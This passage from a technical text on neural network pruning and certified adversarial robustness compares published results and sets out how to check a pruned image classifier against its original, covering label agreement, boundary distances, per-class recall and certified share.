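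They also added a penalty for instability to the training loss. If l and u are the lower and upper limits on a neuron's pre-activation, the penalty is −tanh(1 + lu). The product lu is negative exactly when the neuron can switch, so the penalty is close to 1 for a very unstable neuron and close to −1 for a very stable one.

The first two rows of the next table show the effect of this penalty. The other rows come from *Can Pruning Improve Certified Robustness of Neural Networks?* (2022), in which Li, Chen and colleagues trained networks on FGSM examples and repeatedly removed the smallest weights until 3% of the weights in the convolutional layers remained.

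| Data and radius | Change | Accuracy | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | Stability penalty | 98.94% → 98.68% | 95.12% → 95.13% | 91.58% → 94.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Stability penalty | 50.69% → 40.45% | 31.28% → 26.78% | 7.09% → 20.27% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | Pruning | 85.2% → 80.2% | 81.2% → 75.3% | 1.5% → 39.0% |
| SVHN, 2/255 | Pruning | 94.8% → 92.3% | 89.2% → 84.4% | 2.0% → 31.0% |
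| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Pruning | 82.4% → 62.2% | 68.6% → 55.4% | 1.5% → 23.5% |

In the last four rows, the certified share rises steeply while accuracy under attack falls. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the true share of robust inputs lay between 7.09% and 31.28% before the change and between 20.27% and 26.78% after it. The range is narrower, but the true share may have risen or fallen. The second network is the better choice for someone who needs a proof, although these figures don't show that its boundary is farther from the data.

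The evidence that pruning really improves robustness is stronger for networks trained for certification from the start. Li and colleagues found that pruning such a CIFAR-10 network to 13% of its convolutional weights raised ordinary accuracy from 54.1% to 61.0% and the certified share from 43.0% to 50.1%. However, they verified the networks from every round of pruning on the same 200 test images and reported the best, which favors pruning because there was only one unpruned network. Sehwag and colleagues found a smaller gain. The certified share of their larger CIFAR-10 network rose from 45.5% to 47.0% with 10% of the weights, but fell to 39.4% with 1%. HYDRA's advantage over magnitude pruning is also less clear with certified training. When Li and colleagues reran HYDRA's code on SVHN, magnitude pruning gave the higher certified share at all three sparsities.

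Removing whole neurons helps verifiers more than removing single weights, according to *Verification of Neural Networks* (2020). Complete verifiers could not handle most unpruned networks with 896 neurons within ten minutes. After neuron pruning, some combinations of settings and verifier could handle every network tested. In *Fast SDP certification of neural networks*, Boyer et al. (2026) removed neurons that were always active, which more than halved the computing time of one certification method but weakened its bounds.

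### How to check a pruned network

Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues (2021) found in *Lost in Pruning* that how much pruning a network tolerates varies greatly from task to task, so pruning that preserves test accuracy may still hurt performance on noisy or unfamiliar inputs. Four comparisons between the original and the pruned network cover most of what can go wrong. They should use the same inputs for both networks and exclude any inputs used to choose the pruned one.

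1. **Label agreement.** Count the inputs that get the same label from both networks. Equal accuracy is not enough, since two networks that are each 95% accurate can disagree on 10% of inputs.
2. **Boundary distances.** Run the same minimum-distance attacks on both networks and compare the results input by input, because an average can hide large losses. Also try each network's adversarial examples on the other. The distance has certainly fallen if an attack on the pruned network succeeds within a radius that a verifier certified for the original. An apparent increase may only mean that the attack failed.
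3. **Recall for each class.** Compute the share of each class's inputs that the network labels correctly, with and without an attack.
4. **Certified share.** Use the same verifier, radius and time limit for both networks, and report the certified, successfully attacked and undecided inputs separately.

Two networks that assign the same labels to a sample may still disagree on the inputs in between. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) prove in *Revisiting Differential Verification* that deciding whether two ReLU networks agree on a whole polytope of inputs is coNP-complete. Over a large domain, a pruned network will usually disagree with the original somewhere, because the labels differ wherever pruning has moved the boundary. Their tool, VeryDiff, can instead check whether the networks agree wherever the original is sufficiently confident, which excludes the inputs closest to the boundary.

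The third comparison matters because pruning harms some classes more than others. Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, pruned a network that classified faces by ethnicity. Accuracy tended to rise for the largest group, 42% of the data, but dropped sharply for the smallest, 7% of the data. In the overall accuracy, a gain of 5 points for the largest group would cancel a loss of 30 points for the smallest. They attribute the harm partly to how close a group's examples lie to the decision boundary. For two classes, their bound on a group's loss contains the factor p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of one class. This factor is 0.25 on the boundary and about 0.01 at p = 0.99.

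A robustness certificate for either the original or the pruned network can sometimes reduce the work of certifying the other. If pruning changes no score by more than τ anywhere within the radius, it changes the margin between two classes by at most 2τ. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) uses this bound to extend a certificate from a pruned network to the original, and the same argument works in the other direction. For example, the original three-neuron network has a margin of at least 1.8 within 0.2 of (2, −1). The merge lowers f1 by at most 1.2 there and leaves f2 unchanged, so the margin is still at least 0.6 and the label stays the same.

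A pruned network should not be deployed for a safety-critical use if a permitted change, within the radius that the application must tolerate, makes it mislabel an input it has to get right. Running the altered input through the deployed network confirms the failure, and gains on other measures, such as average distance or certified share, do not make up for it. If the application requires proof, an undecided input should also prevent deployment. The same standard applies to the unpruned network, and the CIFAR-10 networks in this section fail it with or without pruning.
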